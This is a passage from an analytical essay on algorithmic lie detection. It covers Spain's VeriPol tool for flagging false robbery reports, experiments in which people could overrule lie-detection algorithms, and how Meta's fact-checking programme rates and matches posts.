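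Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound on precision, because some liars may have refused to confess. But it is a lower bound only if everybody who confessed had lied and the people questioned were typical of those flagged. Some people confess to things they have not done, and the paper cites research on false confessions. A robbery victim who learns that a computer has classified her story as false might withdraw it just to end the interview, and her withdrawal would be counted as a correct classification.

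The confessions also depended on how well the officers conducted the interviews. The visiting specialists might have obtained almost as many confessions by picking suspicious reports themselves. A better test would have included people whose reports scored low and hidden the scores from the interviewers. Because officers followed up only high-scoring reports, the pilot cannot show how many false reports VeriPol missed.

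The developers also point to the 25 false reports confirmed in Murcia and 39 in Málaga within a week, compared with averages of 3.33 and 12.14 for the whole month of June in 2008–2016. This comparison is misleading because the police were working through about five months of open cases with expert help. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its table gives 31 cases for Murcia and 49 for Málaga, but the reported confession rate for Málaga, 84.78%, fits 39 confessions from 46 people and cannot come from 49 confessions.

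### How many flags would be right

Even if the error rates in the paper were right, the precision of VeriPol's flags would depend on the base rate of false reports. The police proved 3.98% of the 2015 reports false. The developers thought the real share could be much higher, because 81.25% of robbery cases were still open. They roughly estimated it at 57%, the share in the department that had been most successful at proving reports false.

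In 2019, the police ran VeriPol on 49,702 complaints and used it, along with other means, to conclude that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 reports under each base rate.

| | 57% of reports false | 4.7% of reports false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 528 of 570 | 44 of 47 |
| True reports flagged | 42 of 430 | 93 of 953 |
| Precision | 93% | 32% |

With the lower base rate, about two out of three flagged reports would come from people who had told the truth. The program wrongly flags the same proportion of true reports in both columns, but the second column has more than twice as many true reports.

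AlgorithmWatch reports different error rates from the paper, with VeriPol classifying 5 of 100 true reports as false and 11 of 100 false reports as true. In the paper's comparison with the two officers, VeriPol wrongly flagged 11% of the true reports and missed about 4% of the false ones, so AlgorithmWatch may have swapped the two kinds of error. With AlgorithmWatch's rates, precision would be about 96% at the higher base rate and 47% at the lower one. With either set of rates, most flags would be wrong if only 4.7% of reports were false.

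Nobody knows what share of reports are false. The 4.7% figure counts only reports that the police concluded were false, so it leaves out any false reports they missed. The 57% figure extrapolates from one exceptional department to the rest of Spain. If false reports were as common among open cases as among closed ones, the share would be about 21% (3.98 divided by 18.75), and precision would be 72%. This is also a guess, because an invented robbery may be easier or harder to close than a real one.

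The Valencia researchers argued that if more than half of all reports were false and VeriPol caught over 90% of those, the police should have found far more false reports than the confirmed 4.7%. They concluded that either the 57% estimate was wrong or VeriPol was missing most of the false reports. Another possibility is that VeriPol flagged many false reports but officers did not follow them up or the complainants did not confess.

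Knowing how many complaints VeriPol flagged would help decide between these explanations. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that it flagged about one in 20. But with a false-positive rate of 9.7%, it would flag almost one in 10 even if every complainant were honest. The police may have used a stricter threshold than the paper did, or the source may have meant the complaints that the police finally judged false, which were also about one in 20.

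### The developers' case and the fall in use

The developers had sensible reasons for wanting such a tool, because false reports take up police time and distort the crime data that police use to decide where to send officers. VeriPol was much more accurate than the two officers on the same texts. When it wrongly flagged a true report, its score was often close to 50%, so the developers suggested ranking cases by score and letting officers adjust the threshold. Liberatore and colleagues also wrote that police must respect the presumption of innocence, since most complainants are not criminals.

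All 21 officers who answered a survey after the pilot thought VeriPol could be useful for investigating violent robberies. They were a small group of volunteers who had just worked with visiting specialists, so their answers are weak evidence of what the rest of the force thought. AlgorithmWatch later interviewed members of two police associations, who said that many officers had received no proper training. Some of them found the program hardly accurate.

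The police used VeriPol on about 84,000 complaints between its launch in October 2018 and October 2020. In 2022 they used it on only 3,762. The police told the Valencia researchers that they had detected 511 false robbery reports that year by any means, but could not say in how many of those cases an officer had used VeriPol. VeriPol's success rate therefore cannot be calculated from these figures, although Civio reports that the police judged 511 of the 3,762 complaints false.

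The police said the decline was partly because nobody had updated the program. Thieves steal different things over time, and a word list from 2015 that includes the name of a particular Samsung phone was bound to become outdated. The police did not want to encourage officers to use the program until somebody updated it, because they could not be sure it was still as reliable as at the start.

The developers had also hoped that VeriPol would deter people from inventing robberies. The ministry told AlgorithmWatch that the police had detected fewer false reports since the launch. But the number had already fallen from 1,685 in 2015 to 1,259 in 2017, before VeriPol was in general use, and it was 1,212 in 2019. The police told the Valencia researchers that they could not say whether VeriPol had caused any of the decline. The developers had presented a rise in detected false reports during the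 pilot as a success, and the police later presented a fall as a success. Without knowing how many people invent robberies, nobody can tell whether a fall means that fewer people are lying or that the police are catching fewer of them.

### Secrecy and the published word list

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), the Spanish edition of the Valencia report, calls VeriPol the most opaque of the three tools. The researchers suspected that VeriPol could be biased against people who speak Spanish poorly or use a regional variety unlike the one in the training reports. They had no data to test this and admit that many of their conclusions about VeriPol are conjectures. The researchers found that all three tools generally complied with the Spanish law of the time, largely because that law required little.

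In February 2023, Civio asked the Interior Ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications and other documents, and the ministry refused. Spain's Council for Transparency and Good Governance ordered the ministry to release the information in October 2023, but Civio received only links to press releases about the program and its award from a police foundation. When Civio asked in December 2024 which stations had used VeriPol and how many complaints it had flagged, the ministry replied that the police had stopped using it on 21 October 2024, and again refused to give usage data.

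The ministry said it ended VeriPol because the program lacked validity in judicial proceedings. This is a strange reason, since the developers had presented it as an aid to investigation, with a confession still needed to close a case. The explanation also leaves unclear whether the ministry thought the program worked.

The 2018 paper made much of the rule public in a table of the words and their weights, translated into English. Civio asked the authors for the original Spanish list but did not get it. The translation shows what kinds of words mattered, but it can't be used to recompute a score because one English word can stand for several Spanish ones.

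With the Spanish list and the full formula, a defence lawyer could have recalculated the score of a client's report, much as Schmidt did with statcheck's flags on his papers. The lawyer might have found that the score was high because of the words "helmet" and "behind", and pointed out that robbers on motorcycles do wear helmets and approach people from behind. But the lawyer would have needed to know that an officer had run VeriPol on the report, and the police could not tell which of their cases had involved the program. They would have had to record each score and disclose it to the person concerned.

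A liar could have used the list too. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues say in their abstract that the model shows "how to get away with false reporting". Someone inventing a robbery could leave out the insurance policy and mention a bus, a beard and a helpful neighbour. The officer would still choose the final wording, and some useful details are risky to invent because the police can ask the neighbour or the doctor, though inventing a beard carries no such risk. After 2018, secrecy did little to prevent this kind of lying, since anyone who had read the paper knew which details to add. Secrecy mainly disadvantaged people who wanted to challenge a particular score.

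### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes polygraphs as high-risk AI, which according to Civio means stricter requirements for review, updating and transparency. The police used VeriPol for the same purpose as a polygraph, so the same rules would probably have covered it, even though it did not measure pulse or breathing. The Spanish edition of the Valencia report concludes that VeriPol would meet the Act's definition of AI, but does not assess whether it would comply with the Act.

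Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide against using the system and override it. An officer using VeriPol would have needed to know that a flag could easily be wrong and that a confession obtained because of the flag was weak evidence that the flag was right.

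These duties did not yet apply when the police stopped using VeriPol. An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses such as police lie detection and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies can make matters worse. In his view, the vast majority of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors and biases. By assuming otherwise, he argues, the policies give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed tools and make it easier for vendors and policymakers to avoid responsibility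 for the harm.

VeriPol's developers wrote that decisions based on its score were "left to the officers and are their responsibility". A ministry source likewise told AlgorithmWatch that the program's use depended on the officers' ability and expertise. If a robbery victim had withdrawn a true report under pressure, the blame would have fallen on the interviewing officer, even though the program had prompted the interview and the officer could not check its error rate.

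A defender of human oversight could reply that removing the officer would have been worse. VeriPol could not close a case by itself, and an officer who believed a complainant could ignore the score. The AI Act also does not rely on the officer alone, because it sets separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and record-keeping. These are good reasons to keep the oversight duty, but they do not address Green's point about evidence. A police force could address it by comparing the decisions of officers who see the score with those of officers who don't, on cases where other evidence shows what happened. Researchers have made similar comparisons in laboratory studies where people could overrule a lie-detection algorithm.

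## Experiments in which people could overrule a lie-detection algorithm

The police rarely learn for certain who lied to them, so they can't easily test whether officers improve on an algorithm's verdicts. Psychologists can test this by asking some people to lie and recording who did. They then ask other people to judge the statements, and show some of these judges the algorithm's verdicts. In several of these experiments, the judges who saw the verdicts would have done better by copying them.

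### Free and limited overruling

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), Kleinberg and Verschuere asked people online to describe their most important non-work activity of the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. Some told the truth, and the others had to pretend that an activity planned by another participant was their own. After exclusions, 1,640 statements remained. The journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, came out in 2021.

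The researchers used software to sort the statements' words into 93 categories, then trained an algorithm on 80% of the statements to learn which categories went with lying. It classified 69% of the remaining statements correctly. The researchers then showed 325 of the remaining statements to 586 judges, who earned £0.25 for each correct verdict. Each judge rated five statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive).

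The slider started at 50 for judges working alone. For judges who could overrule the algorithm, it started at the algorithm's estimate of the probability that the statement was a lie, and they could move it anywhere. A last group had the same starting point but could move the slider at most 10 points in either direction. The researchers averaged each statement's three or so ratings within each group and used the average as the verdict.

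| | Accuracy | Lies detected | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| Judges alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Judges free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

Judges who could overrule the algorithm performed almost exactly like judges who had never seen its estimate. Both groups agreed with the algorithm on about 47% of the statements, so seeing the estimate seems to have had no effect on their verdicts.

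The 10-point limit prevented most of the damage but did not make the verdicts more accurate than the algorithm's. Judges under the limit wrongly accused fewer honest writers than the algorithm did (26% versus 40%) but missed more of the lies (40% versus 24%).

### Truth bias

Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the drop in accuracy to truth bias. Whether or not they saw the algorithm's estimate, judges who were free to decide for themselves called about three-quarters of the statements truthful, although only about half were. That is much higher than the 57% of messages that people called true in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis.

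Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, attributes the bias to the rarity of lies in everyday life. People assume honesty because they are usually right to, and they become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as a contradiction or a warning from someone else. An invented plan to attend a wedding gives them no such prompt.

Truth bias explains which errors the judges made, but not why they lost all of the algorithm's information. If every judge had moved the slider 20 points towards the truthful end, many lies would have passed as truths, but lies would still have scored higher on average than truths. Researchers measure this ordering with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and moving every score by the same amount doesn't change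 the AUC. The AUC was 0.75 for the algorithm and 0.49 for the judges who could overrule it, so the judges had also mixed up the order of the scores.

Kleinberg and Verschuere also found that judges moved lies towards the truthful end almost twice as far as they moved truths. The algorithm had usually placed lies closer to the deceptive end, so a judge who ignored the starting position would have had to move them further. The difference therefore doesn't have to mean that the judges were especially trusting of liars.

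### Judges who could buy the prediction

People may also hesitate to call somebody a liar because the accusation does harm. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built this harm into an experiment, reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They collected one true and one false statement about weekend plans from each of 768 writers. A writer earned £2 if a judge believed the lie. The team trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to classify the statements, and it was right 66.9% of the time.

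Each of 2,040 judges then read one statement and earned £0.50 for a correct verdict. The judges knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The 510 judges who worked alone accused only 19.2% of writers. They were right 46.5% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing.

Another 510 judges all saw the algorithm's prediction. Their accuracy was 56.5%, about halfway between the algorithm's and that of the people working alone, and they accused 30.4% of writers of lying. When the algorithm predicted a truth, 87% of judges agreed, but when it predicted a lie, only 40% did.

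Another group of judges could buy the prediction for £0.05, and 31% of them did. When the algorithm predicted a lie, 85% of the buyers made an accusation. The judges who didn't buy it accused 19.7% of writers, about the same share as the judges who worked alone. Because so few people bought the prediction, the whole group's accuracy was only 50.8%.

To test whether the buyers were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let a fourth group ask for the prediction and then withheld it. Of those who had asked, 28.1% made an accusation, compared with 20.8% of those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who want the prediction are not inherently more prone to accuse. But only about 160 people asked, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

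The researchers also suggest that most of the people who saw a prediction without asking for it ignored it completely. The group's accusation rate was about what it would have been if 30% of them had behaved like buyers and the rest like people working alone. But the rate could also have resulted from everyone giving the prediction a little weight, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations because each judge gave only one verdict.

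The harm to writers probably explains only a small part of the reluctance to accuse. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe no penalty for writers the judges disbelieved, yet their judges were nearly as trusting. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who said they would feel guilty about a wrong accusation were also no less likely to ask for the algorithm's prediction. People asked for it more often if they thought the algorithm was better at the task than they were.

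### When overruling improves accuracy

A short formula shows how good a judge must be at finding an algorithm's mistakes. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the algorithm is right in a share *a* of cases. The judge overrules a share *o* of all its verdicts, and the algorithm was wrong in a share *w* of those. Each overruled mistake becomes a correct verdict, which adds *ow* to the accuracy. Each overruled correct verdict becomes a mistake, which takes away *o*(1 − *w*). The new accuracy is

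*a* + *ow* − *o*(1 − *w*) = *a* + *o*(2*w* − 1).

Overruling therefore improves accuracy only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases where the judge overruled it (*w* > 1/2).

When von Schenk and colleagues showed every judge a prediction, the judges rejected 195 of the 326 "lie" predictions and 24 of the 184 "truth" predictions. They overruled 219 of 510 predictions, or 42.9%. The results table doesn't list how many of those 219 predictions were wrong, but we can calculate it from the accuracy figures. The algorithm classified 341 statements correctly and the judges 288, which is 53 fewer. The 219 reversals therefore consisted of 83 corrections and 136 new mistakes, so *w* was 37.9%.

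Putting these numbers into the formula gives 66.9% + 42.9% × (2 × 0.379 − 1) = 56.5%, as in the paper. This is not an independent check, because *w* was calculated from the paper's accuracy figure. The accusation figures provide a better check. The judges made 155 accusations, 94 right and 61 wrong, so they believed 194 of the 255 honest writers. Adding 94 and 194 again gives 288 correct judgments.

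Kleinberg and Verschuere published counts of how often judges and algorithm were each right, so *w* can be read directly from their data.

| | Algorithm's accuracy (*a*) | Share overruled (*o*) | Share of overruled verdicts that were wrong (*w*) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 69.4% | 53.2% | 30.9% | 49.0% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, limited to 10 points | 68.8% | 15.9% | 45.1% | 67.3% |
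| von Schenk and colleagues, all shown the prediction | 66.9% | 42.9% | 37.9% | 56.5% |

The 49.0% is slightly below the 51% that Kleinberg and Verschuere report for the same group. Their counts cover only 310 of the 325 statements. Both figures are close to what guessing would produce.

If a judge overruled verdicts at random, the share of overrulings that were right would match the algorithm's overall error rate. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's counts, that rate was 30.6%, and the judges were right in 30.9% of their overrulings, so they showed no ability to find the algorithm's mistakes. The judges in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues did a little better, overruling 49% of the wrong predictions and 40% of the correct ones. But the algorithm was right twice as often as it was wrong, so to improve on its accuracy they would have had to overrule wrong predictions at more than twice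 the rate of correct ones. A more accurate algorithm is harder to improve on because the required ratio is higher, at more than nine to one for an algorithm that is right 90% of the time.

The 10-point limit did little harm because it let judges reverse a verdict only when the algorithm put the probability of a lie between 40% and 60%, a range in which it was often wrong. Social media companies often use a similar design, in which software decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to people. But the judges did not help with uncertain statements. Judges with no limit were right about 55% of the 180 statements in this range, compared with 62% for the algorithm.

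### Fewer accusations of honest people

Missed lies and false accusations count equally in an accuracy score. Readers can calculate the number of each from the percentages that von Schenk and colleagues report.

| | Liars accused (of 255) | Honest writers accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 40 | 58 |
| Judges shown the prediction | 94 | 61 |
| Algorithm alone | 206 | 120 |

Judges who saw the algorithm's prediction accused 54 more liars than judges working alone, and only 3 more honest writers. If they had copied the algorithm, they would have accused another 112 liars and another 59 honest writers. Someone who considers a false accusation more than about twice as bad as a missed lie could reasonably prefer the judges' verdicts.

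The judges' caution would also look better if lies were less common than in this experiment, where half of the statements were false. If only 10% were false and error rates stayed the same, the judges who saw the prediction would be right 72% of the time and the algorithm 56%. The judges would be more accurate than the algorithm whenever fewer than about 35% of statements were false. When lies are rare, most "lie" predictions are wrong, as most of VeriPol's flags would have been if 4.7% of reports were false, so a judge who rejects many of them will usually be right to do so. This doesn't make the judges good at detecting lies, because somebody who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time if 10% were false.

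### Telling judges how accurate the algorithm is

People might overrule an algorithm less often if they knew how reliable it was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, told 373 people that a lie-detection model was either 54% or 89% accurate. The model did not exist, but the researchers knew which statements were lies, so they could make up predictions that were right at the stated rate. Each participant judged ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, and saw how confident the model supposedly was about each one.

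People followed the 89% model more closely than the 54% model, but still made its verdicts worse. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. With the 54% model, their AUC was 0.57, not significantly better than the model's 0.54. Many people seem to have overestimated themselves. On a scale from 1 (the algorithm performs better) to 10 (I perform better), those who had used the 89% model gave an average answer of 5.95. People who rated their own performance higher also departed further from the model.

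On a 100-point scale, participants rated statements an average of 19 points more truthful than the model did when it predicted a lie, and 5 points less truthful when it predicted a truth. The gap between their ratings and the model's widened as the model became more confident. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people resist confident accusations.

The measure itself partly produces this pattern, because someone who ignored the model and always left the slider near the middle would be far from a confident prediction and close to an uncertain one. This would not explain why people departed so much further from predictions of lying than from predictions of truth. That difference is better evidence of truth bias or of reluctance to accuse.

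### Advice before and after forming a view

*Golden Balls* was a British television game show in which two contestants played for an average prize of more than £13,000. After talking to each other, each secretly chose to split or steal. If both chose to split, they shared the money. If only one chose to steal, that contestant took all of it, and if both did, neither got anything. Nearly all contestants said beforehand that they would split, but 46% chose to steal.

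In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) used clips of these conversations to test whether the timing of an algorithm's advice matters. Viewers watched 20 clips and predicted whether the contestants would split or steal. For some viewers, four of the clips carried a flag from an algorithm that predicted these choices better than people did. Two flags marked a contestant as very likely to steal, and two as very likely to split.

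Viewers who saw the flag before the clip relied on it heavily. The gap between their predictions for the two kinds of flagged contestant grew more than fivefold, and their accuracy improved significantly. Flags shown after the clip had a much weaker effect and did not significantly improve accuracy. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A viewer who has seen a "steal" flag watches the clip for signs of dishonesty, while one who sees the flag afterwards compares it with their own opinion. Viewers who saw the flag afterwards also became more confident in their own ability.

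Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that the timing of advice could explain why people follow algorithms in some studies and ignore them in others. They cite a study in which restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the restaurants themselves largely ignored an algorithm's ranking. They also say that people in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment received advice after forming a view. This is doubtful, because the slider, set at the algorithm's estimate, was below the statement, where judges could see it while they read.

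Early advice makes people overrule the algorithm less, which helps only if most of the verdicts they would have overruled were correct. When the algorithm wrongly flags an honest contestant, a viewer who has seen the flag will look for signs of dishonesty. The experiment limited this risk by flagging only predictions with a probability above 70%, where the algorithm was more reliable. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch the algorithm's mistakes might do better to record their verdicts before showing them its prediction.

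### Judging only how detailed an account is

People can also detect lies more accurately with a better method. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, and videotaped and live interviews. Participants who could use any signal they liked, such as eye contact, nervous behaviour or how emotional the story was (University of Amsterdam, 2023), did no better than chance. Participants who judged only how much detail an account gave about people, places and times could consistently tell lies from truths.

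Liars tend to give less detail because they have to remember what they invented and know that somebody might check it. Considering other cues as well seems to make people's judgements worse. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* gives the figures for the last two studies. In the eighth, people who judged only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who also judged three other cues. In the ninth, people who judged only detail also had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict, and the corresponding figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

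By the opening section's definitions, an instruction to use any signal is a standard, while an instruction to call an account a lie if its detail rating is below a certain level is close to a rule. Judges following the second instruction still need judgement to rate the detail, but they no longer decide which signals to use.

The method did not work in a later study with Arabic speakers. Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, showed each of 217 native Arabic speakers one of two police-style interviews about a damaged laptop. The honest man gave 41 details about the event and the liar gave 17. Some participants had to rate the detail from 1 to 10 and treat a rating of 5 or below as a sign of lying.

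Dando and colleagues report that 23% of the observers with this instruction correctly identified the liar, compared with 43% of those without it. These percentages appear to be mislabelled. They correspond to 26 and 48 observers, a total of 74, which is the number in the whole study who said "lie" about either man. Only 51 correctly identified the liar. The instruction made observers less likely to say "lie", but the percentages don't show how many of the instructed observers recognised the liar.

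The ratings suggest that the problem was that the researchers set the cut-off too low. Observers noticed the difference in detail, giving the honest man 7.07 on average and the liar 5.96. But 5.96 was above the cut-off, so the rule classified a typical rating of the liar as a sign of honesty. A cut-off between 6 and 7 would have separated the two averages. With only one liar and one honest man, the study can't show whether the difference is particular to Arabic speakers.

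It is difficult to set a threshold without a comparison. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that people who judge a series of statements gradually learn what counts as short or detailed in that series. A police officer usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with, so experiments with many statements may exaggerate how well a cue works in practice. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* also points out that researchers usually measure detail by transcribing an interview and counting the pieces of information, which a border guard has no time to do.

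### Clinical prediction, statistical prediction and the broken leg

Psychologists found long ago that simple rules have an advantage over free judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts, who weighed evidence by judgement, with formulas that combined it mechanically to predict outcomes such as how patients would respond to treatment or whether prisoners would reoffend. In almost all of the studies, the formula was at least as accurate as the expert.

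One reason is that people give weight to uninformative evidence. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024) studied a game in which two players see the same seven red and blue cards. A computer picks a card for each player, and players can win by falsely reporting that theirs was blue. If only one of the seven cards is blue, a report of blue is suspicious. Participants relied too little on these odds. They were more suspicious when they had just lied themselves, although their own lies were not evidence of whether the other player was lying.

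Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone can see that one matters more here than the factors the formula includes. In the overruling formula, *w* is close to 1 for such exceptions.

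Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that their judges would notice something similar. They gave the example of a person who claims to be planning a trip to London and says they will take the Underground from Stansted Airport, where it doesn't run. An algorithm that counts categories of words would miss this, but a person who knows London would see it at once. However, the judges read about strangers' private plans, and Kleinberg and Verschuere acknowledge that the judges may not have known enough to notice anything implausible.

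Police officers can obtain information that isn't in the text. Brennen and Magnussen recommend letting a suspect give a free account and only later revealing independent evidence that might contradict it. An officer who overrules a "true" verdict because a security camera shows the complainant somewhere else has found a "broken leg" (a decisive fact the algorithm lacked), but the complainant looking nervous doesn't count as one.

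Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that found a similar pattern across many tasks. Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people alone outperformed the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone did better. The overruling formula shows why this is likely. If people always impose their own verdict, the final accuracy is theirs, so *w* exceeds one half only if they are more accurate than the algorithm. Less accurate people can still improve the result, but only if they choose which disagreements to act on and the algorithm is wrong in most of them.

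People do not always reduce the accuracy of a better algorithm when they can overrule it. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe an earlier study in which people who saw an algorithm's verdicts on hotel reviews identified fakes with 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the best algorithm. But fake hotel reviews are unusually easy to recognise, partly because their writers have often never been to the hotel, so people had little room to improve or worsen the results.

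### Lies with little at stake

These experiments have an important advantage over the trials of VeriPol because the researchers assigned people to lie, and so knew which statements were false without needing confessions. In most of the experiments, they also assigned judges at random to work with or without the algorithm, so the difference between the groups is good evidence of the algorithm's effect.

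But the liars had little to lose. Although the writers in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.45 out of 10, nobody who failed would have faced prosecution or lost an insurance payment. People with more at stake may prepare their stories better, or become so careful that they sound unnatural. An algorithm trained on invented weekend plans might fail to detect their lies, in which case a human judge's corrections could be more useful. The size of the accuracy losses in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a police station.

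*Golden Balls* provides some evidence about higher stakes, because contestants could win or lose thousands of pounds. Viewers were still poor at predicting who would steal, and the algorithm did significantly better. So low stakes for the liar are unlikely to be the only reason people perform badly. But the viewers had little to lose, and an investigator whose mistake could send an innocent person to court might take more care.

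The judges were also members of the public. The two police officers who assessed reports for VeriPol's developers did not share the judges' truth bias. Officers like them might nearly always accept an algorithm's decision to label a statement false, and overrule it mainly when it labelled one true.

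## Meta's fact-checking programme: professional judgement with automated matching

In 2016 Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying independent fact-checkers to judge posts on its platforms. It ended the programme in the United States in April 2025 but still runs it in most other countries. Unlike the judges in the lie-detection experiments, these reviewers research a claim before they judge it, and no algorithm gives them a verdict to accept or overrule. Instead, software picks out posts for them to check and copies their verdicts to other posts, so one journalist's decision can put a label on thousands of posts the journalist has never seen.

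### From the queue to the label

According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the software looks for likely misinformation using how people respond to a post, whether they report it as false and whether their comments express disbelief. Fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. Meta may show a suspected post lower in people's feeds before a checker has looked at it, so a prediction alone can reduce a post's audience.

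Checkers need certification from the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Gazeta's *Como funciona checagem de fake news no Facebook e Instagram*, a Brazilian explainer, lists the international network's criteria as non-partisanship, openness about sources, funding and methods, and an honest corrections policy. Thirteen American organisations, including Reuters, the Associated Press and PolitiFact, had this certification when Meta announced the end of the US programme. The criteria govern how checkers work, but the checkers decide the verdict on each claim.

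In *content fact checkers prioritize*, Meta also tells checkers to favour viral hoaxes and provably false claims that are timely and consequential, and exempts general opinion, minor inaccuracies and anything politicians say. PolitiFact could rate Trump's claim about manufacturing jobs False on its own website, but could not have rated the same claim on Facebook if Trump had posted it. The Dutch news site NU.nl left the programme in 2019 because of the exemption for politicians, according to Tweakers' *Meta gaat stoppen met factchecken en stapt over naar communitynotes*.

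A checker who has investigated a post publishes an article about it. Sarawak Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking programme works* explains that the checker then enters the article's address into an interface that links the article to the post. The checker also chooses one of six ratings. The table condenses the definitions from the May 2024 version of Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* and adds what happens to the post.

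| Rating | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| False | No basis in fact, including real footage offered as proof of an unrelated event | Label, far fewer people see the post |
| Altered | Image, audio or video edited or synthesised in a way that could mislead | Label, far fewer people see the post |
| Partly false | Some factual inaccuracies, or a mix in which false claims do not predominate | Label, somewhat fewer people see the post |
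| Missing context | Implies a false claim without directly stating it | Label, generally no limit on distribution |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not recognise at once | No label, but a link to the checker's article |
| True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading | No label, but a link to the checker's article on Facebook |

Meta also rejects advertisements that contain content with any of the first four ratings. It stops recommending accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content, and temporarily bars them from advertising and earning money.

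Most of the definitions are standards in Kaplow's sense, because a checker must decide what "could mislead" or which claims "predominate". Something close to a rule then sets the consequence of each rating. Meta says it does not change the ratings, so the checker's judgement largely determines how many people see the post, although the checker does not directly control its distribution.

### One post and three possible ratings

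Rappler reported that when Facebook introduced the "missing context" rating, it gave the example of a post claiming that funding for a government programme had been "zeroed out" when the government had only reduced it. This example no longer clearly fits the rating under the 2024 definitions, because "missing context" is for posts that imply a false claim without stating it, and this post states one. "Partly false" seems closer, because it covers wrong numbers that could be an interpretation of something that did happen, and one of Meta's examples is a miscalculation of a government programme's cost. A strict checker could choose "false", on the grounds that nobody could interpret a reduction in funding as the removal of all funding.

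The size of the cut ought to matter. "Zeroed out" would be a slight exaggeration if the programme's budget fell from $10 million to $200,000, just enough to pay for closing its office, but badly wrong if $8 million remained. The definitions set no threshold. A rule such as "false if more than a tenth of the money remains" would settle the rating but would be too harsh on a post about a programme that had stopped all its work and kept 15% of its money for redundancy payments.

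The rating could change if the claim were presented differently. An accurate chart that starts in an unusually generous year could be rated as missing context, because its true figures would imply a false conclusion. A column urging readers to vote against the people who "zeroed out" the programme could be rated partly false, since Meta allows checkers to rate opinion based on false information. The checker would first have to decide whether the column was really an opinion. If a senator wrote the same column, Meta's exemption would prevent any rating.

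The choice among the three ratings would determine how far the post spread, and a "false" rating would also bring its author closer to the penalties for repeat offenders.

### Copying a verdict to other posts

Once a fact-checker has rated a post, Meta's software looks for identical or almost identical content and labels that too. It generally does not label posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. For example, "they nearly zeroed out the programme" might be accurate when "they zeroed out the programme" is not.

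Matching lets the programme label far more posts than people could judge one at a time. Daily Maverick's *Meta is abandoning fact checking* (2025) reports warnings on more than 9.2 million pieces of Facebook content in Australia in 2023, including reshares. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, cites Meta's own reports that 49.34 million items received a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. He compares this with the United States, where notes written by users replaced professional checks and Meta had published just over 50,000 of them after a year and a half.

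Mündges considers matching the most likely reason for the difference, since every copy of a post needs its own note. One verdict on a popular hoax can produce thousands of labels, so the numbers of separate claims that the two systems addressed could be much closer than the totals. But the number of labels still matters to users, because somebody who sees an unlabelled copy of a hoax gets no benefit from the label on the original.

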